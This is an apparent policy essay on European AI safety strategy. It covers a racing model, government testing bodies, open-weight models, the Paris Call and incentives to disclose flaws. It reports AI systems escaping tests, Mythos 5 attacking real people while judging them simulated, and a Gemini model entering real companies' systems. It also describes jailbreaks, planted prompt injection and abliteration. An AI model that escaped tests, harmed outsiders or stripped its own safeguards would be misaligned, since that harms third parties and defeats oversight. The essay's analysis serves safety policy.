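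Adding teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is greatly simplified. All teams draw their capabilities from the same range and feel the same enmity towards one another, though real companies start with very different resources. The model also has only one race, whereas real companies release new AI models every few months and can learn from smaller accidents. It has no regulators to punish carelessness and no customers who leave a company whose product harms them. The percentages therefore don't measure the actual risk of an AI disaster, and the model is more useful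 for comparing policies.

On that basis, allies should prefer one joint project to several national ones. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and the merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha is a small example. Buying access from American companies, the option *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* concentrates on, would add no teams.

### Can developers check one another?

Supporters of having more AI developers can reply that if there are only two or three companies, nobody can contradict them. A country with its own AI laboratory has people who know how to train a model and can recognise when a foreign company's safety claims are weak. Rival models also make it possible to test whether a flaw is unusual, as Anthropic did in June when it compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, which both found the same vulnerabilities. The researchers who reported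 the flaw in Fable 5 worked for Amazon, which also develops its own models.

A country can check developers without building a frontier model, as testers at Britain's AISI showed after an accident of their own. In July, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation to find out why.

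The researchers found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on weak grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers therefore advised testers to treat such behaviour as evidence of a real fault, even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

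Supporters of having more AI developers want this kind of criticism, and here it came from a government body that sells no models. Unlike commercial rivals, AISI has no reason to exaggerate a developer's faults. But its work also carries risks, because the accident happened during a test. If five allied countries each ran similar tests, a model could escape from five more places.

### The safety of Chinese open-weight models

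Chinese open-weight models are easier for allies to test but harder to control. AISI or a university can download Kimi K3 and study it for as long as it likes without permission from Beijing, Washington or Moonshot AI. But this testing happens after release, when it is too late to keep a dangerous model off the market.

The most detailed official comparison with American models is an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in material they came across during a task. Several newer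 generations have since overtaken the models tested, so these results are weak evidence about Kimi K3.

Safeguards matter less in an open-weight model because whoever holds the weights can remove them. One method, abliteration, edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. A company that runs its model as an online service can block a customer who asks for help with an attack. It can also add a better classifier that covers every customer, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5. Moonshot AI can do neither for copies of its models that other people have downloaded. There is also no point in protecting the weights from theft once the company has published them.

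The same applies to European open-weight models. Anyone will be able to download EUROPA's model, so its developers will have to decide before release whether it is too dangerous to publish. That decision may be easy for a model well behind the frontier, but it would become harder if Europe caught up.

An ally that switched from Fable 5 to a Chinese model because of the shutdown would therefore probably have weaker limits on dangerous uses. For the bank in Frankfurt, which only wants its letters sorted, the main danger is that a malicious letter contains instructions that hijack the software. The bank can reduce that risk by preventing the model from making payments on its own.

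### Do European rules raise standards elsewhere?

In their safety frameworks, AI companies state which dangers they test for and what they would do if they found one. These documents should be the main evidence that law changes companies' behaviour, but companies began publishing them before the EU's duties applied. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish frameworks. The AI Act's rules for frontier models applied only from August 2025.

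Companies had safety frameworks before the EU regulated them, but EU rules make the frameworks harder to abandon, because a company that ignores its own may now face a fine. The threat of a fine matters because companies wrote the frameworks with competition in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is very close to the reasoning in the racing model, and a rule that binds every company selling in Europe removes some of the pressure to weaken safeguards when a competitor does.

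A law can only do this if its standards are independent of the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that they are only partly independent. The AI Office can demand documents, but the companies still decide much of what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public list of these choices so that regulators could compare companies without telling them what to choose. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

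The four practices would spread differently. A company trains one model for the whole world and keeps the weights in a few places, so stricter testing or security for Europe usually protects people in Canada and Japan too. Limits on dangerous uses are easier to vary, because a company can set its classifiers differently in each country. Incident reports spread least, since a report to Brussels does not automatically reach Tokyo. A company may also have to report the same accident by different deadlines in New York, California and the EU. Filling in several forms costs little compared with training a model, but governments that define incidents differently can't easily combine what they learn.

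American policy has moved in the same direction since the summer's accidents. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). European law may have made the demand look more normal, but the accidents are a simpler explanation.

So far there is little sign that the AI Act's safety duties have delayed a frontier model in Europe. Earlier delays to Google's and Meta's products were mostly about personal data, and Fable 5 was released in Europe on the same day as in America. In 2026 the American government has caused the clearest delays. If European enforcement becomes much stricter, companies may hold models back. Europeans would then have safer but weaker models, while the rest of the world used the new ones without European tests.

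European privacy rules could also work against safety. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to defeat its safeguards. A privacy regulator might accept that reason or decide that a shorter period is enough, but a shorter period would make some attacks harder to trace.

### Who can test an American model before release?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one of the three government bodies that matter most for AI safety standards, tests models under agreements with their developers. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model could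 do if an attacker got past those safeguards. Its staff can also work with classified information.

AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, also depends on companies' cooperation. The EU's AI Office has legal powers but less of a track record.

| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (Britain) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary cooperation | The AI Act |
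| Testing before release | Yes, including models without safeguards | Usually, but not for Mythos 5.1 | No routine right to it |
| Power to force a company | None of its own, but its department controls exports | None | Can demand access to models sold in the EU, and seek fines |

For three years Britain's approach looked like the best of these for an ally, because its testers had early access to American models. AISI received a preview of Mythos in April 2026 and helped test Fable 5 before its June release.

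In September, Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model before release, the first time it had left the institute out, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said that only certain American organisations could use the model. Reports followed two weeks later that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies", and added that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners.

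The US government's wish to test first is reasonable, and officials presented it as existing policy. It could have tested first without shutting Britain out, since the American and British governments both tested Fable 5 before its release. But AISI had to wait until after release for access to Mythos 5.1, which could help attackers break into British networks.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so companies could again give Britain early access. The institute had kept some access even before the reversal. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before the Mythos 5.1 decision became public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On 1 December AISI's cyber team published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests with the models' cyber safeguards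 switched off. Both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network built with no deliberate way in.

Britain was one of Washington's closest partners throughout and had signed Pax Silica, but it lost access because of a White House request that had no force of law. It regained access when officials changed their minds. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to comply, because three months earlier the Commerce Department had sent a letter that cut off Anthropic's customers from its two best models.

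Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, thinks an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and wants governments to make testing mandatory. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. This would have overcome Anthropic's own reluctance, but a company facing an American export order would still have to obey it and give up British customers. AISI would also have no right to test models like Mythos 5.1 that a company offers only to Americans.

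Allies can reduce this risk by sharing staff and results. AISI agreed in May to work more closely with Australia's institute, and on 30 June, the day Washington withdrew its export order, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. An institute with access to a model could test it for the others if the company and Washington let it share its findings. That would be cheaper than five countries each building an institute like AISI, and would mean testing dangerous models at fewer sites.

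### The Paris Call and a wider agreement

The Paris Call of 9 November was an attempt to turn such cooperation into a common system. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments, researchers and companies to develop shared methods for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. A Finnish official could then compare two companies' results without first checking whether they had run the same test.

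Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond the AI Act in one respect, because the Act generally excludes models that a company is still testing. The summer's accidents happened during tests. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential ways to raise concerns. The signatories also agreed to share early warnings of serious incidents and to align how they classify those incidents.

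Most of these promises are weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so they can still refuse. They "acknowledge" the danger of people stripping safeguards from open-weight models but promise nothing specific about it. They also don't commit to protecting weights from theft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

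The Dutch government's copy lists nine governments as signatories, including Britain and Japan, which were missing from the early count of six. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Britain and Japan also signed the American-led San Francisco declaration six days later, so cooperation on safety is evidently easier for Washington's close allies to join than a project to replace American technology.

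The racing model suggests one reason for caution about the public repository. With two teams and both µ and enmity set to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own and each other's capabilities, because closely matched teams cut corners to get ahead. Published test results can reveal that a competitor is close behind. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. A sensible compromise would be to publish results on safeguards and share the most revealing capability scores only among the testing institutes.

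Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the largest economies and which Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board recommends standards and reviews how members apply them, but cannot force a country to comply. A similar board for AI could spot a danger common to several companies. It would be of little use without the United States and China as members, and it could not have stopped the June shutdown. The open letter from The Future Society and others, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to support the idea.

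European leaders have also asked for slower AI development. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay with a similar message, which Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed.

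Von der Leyen's position is awkward because Europe is also trying to catch up. A slower American industry would give EUROPA and Mistral more time, so officials in Washington could suspect that Europe wants a commercial advantage. Europe could answer that suspicion more easily if it accepted the same limits on its own projects.

An agreement to slow down also needs a way to catch anyone who breaks it. In the racing model, all teams would be better off if they agreed to take more precautions, but each would gain by cheating. Governments would have to know how much computing power companies use for training and whether the test results they report are accurate. If the EU learned to check developers' claims itself, as the open letter proposes, that would help detect violations and be useful even without a treaty.

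The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the American midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Uuk, the EU hopes that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make a deal more likely. Von der Leyen sees an opening for talks with Congress but expects them to take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The new Congress could pass safety laws that bring American rules closer to Europe's, but Trump has dismissed most calls for binding rules and could veto them.

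### Would companies report fewer flaws?

Companies that fear a shutdown have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in their models. Amazon sold Fable 5 and owned part of Anthropic, and its report on Fable 5 led to an order that took Anthropic's two newest models off the market. A company in that position might hesitate to report a weakness again. A developer might also look less hard for weaknesses in its own models, since it can't be blamed for hiding something it never found.

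Rivals have the opposite incentive. If one report can take a competitor's best product off the market, companies may rush to officials with minor findings and exaggerate them. Officials would receive more reports but find it harder to tell which ones mattered.

So far companies have continued to disclose accidents. In July OpenAI and Anthropic said their models had escaped from tests, and on 18 September Google said a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies. The US government did not respond to any of these disclosures with an export order like the one in June. Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards.

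This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the accidents had outside victims, such as Hugging Face, who could have gone public themselves. A flaw found by a company's own staff has no outside victim and leaves no trace. The reporting laws in California and the EU concentrate on serious incidents, so they may not cover a weakness that nobody has exploited. Fear of a shutdown would suppress these findings first, and outsiders would not notice that they were missing.

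Anthropic's promises to the government, by contrast, should leave officials less alarmed when somebody finds a flaw. Anthropic says that under the settlement it will quickly tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards, let them test the new protections, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them. It has also promised early access to new models. But the "government partners" in these promises are American, so AISI or the AI Office would have to rely on its own arrangements with Anthropic or on what Washington passed on.

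Bove points out that the company's planned share sale gives it another reason to please the administration. It may therefore tell officials a great deal in private but say less in public, which would leave allies knowing less even if nobody hid anything from the US government.

A shared severity scale could make disclosure less risky. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, similar to the scores that security experts already give software flaws. It has five levels, from 0 for informative findings to 4 for critical ones, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

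Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A trick that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today the same trick would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. By that reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably also have scored 0, because weaker public models found the same vulnerabilities.

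This makes the scale look rather convenient for the company that drafted it, but the principle is reasonable, because blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use another. The scale does not bind the Commerce Department, which could apply a broader standard, and it does not cover dangers outside hacking, such as help with biological weapons. Whoever applies the scale can raise the calculated level but not lower it, so officials who were nervous about a model could rate it as more dangerous than its developer does.

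Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. CAISI, however, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes export orders, so a developer that reports a flaw to CAISI is reporting it to the department that can shut its product down.

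A foreign institute such as Britain's AISI could fill the neutral role because it cannot impose American export controls, so a developer might find it easier to discuss an embarrassing flaw there. The White House's request in September would have closed that route for new models. Whether it stays open affects more than Britain's own safety.

### Do allies still trust American findings?

There is no public evidence that an ally has rejected a CAISI result since June. Allies have mostly tried to get their own access to models, which suggests that they no longer want to depend on American findings alone. The European Commission negotiated for ENISA to get access to Mythos, and AISI published critical research on an American model within three months of its accident.

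The June events gave allies some reason to distinguish CAISI's testers from the officials above them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and considered them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, had barred foreigners from using the model because somebody had bypassed the old safeguards. Both judgments can be right, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness. But an ally who wanted to know how dangerous Fable 5 was would have learned more from the testers than from the order.

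CAISI's independence is also limited. Its new agreements with developers reflect directives from Lutnick, and part of its job is to inform the government about the state of international competition in AI. When it published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements may well have been sound, but a German ministry choosing between an American and a Chinese model would still be reading a comparison written by one seller's government.

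Allies can check CAISI's results on a Chinese open-weight model by downloading the weights and repeating the tests. To check its results on an unreleased American model, they need the company's cooperation, and in September a request from the White House was enough to put that cooperation in doubt.
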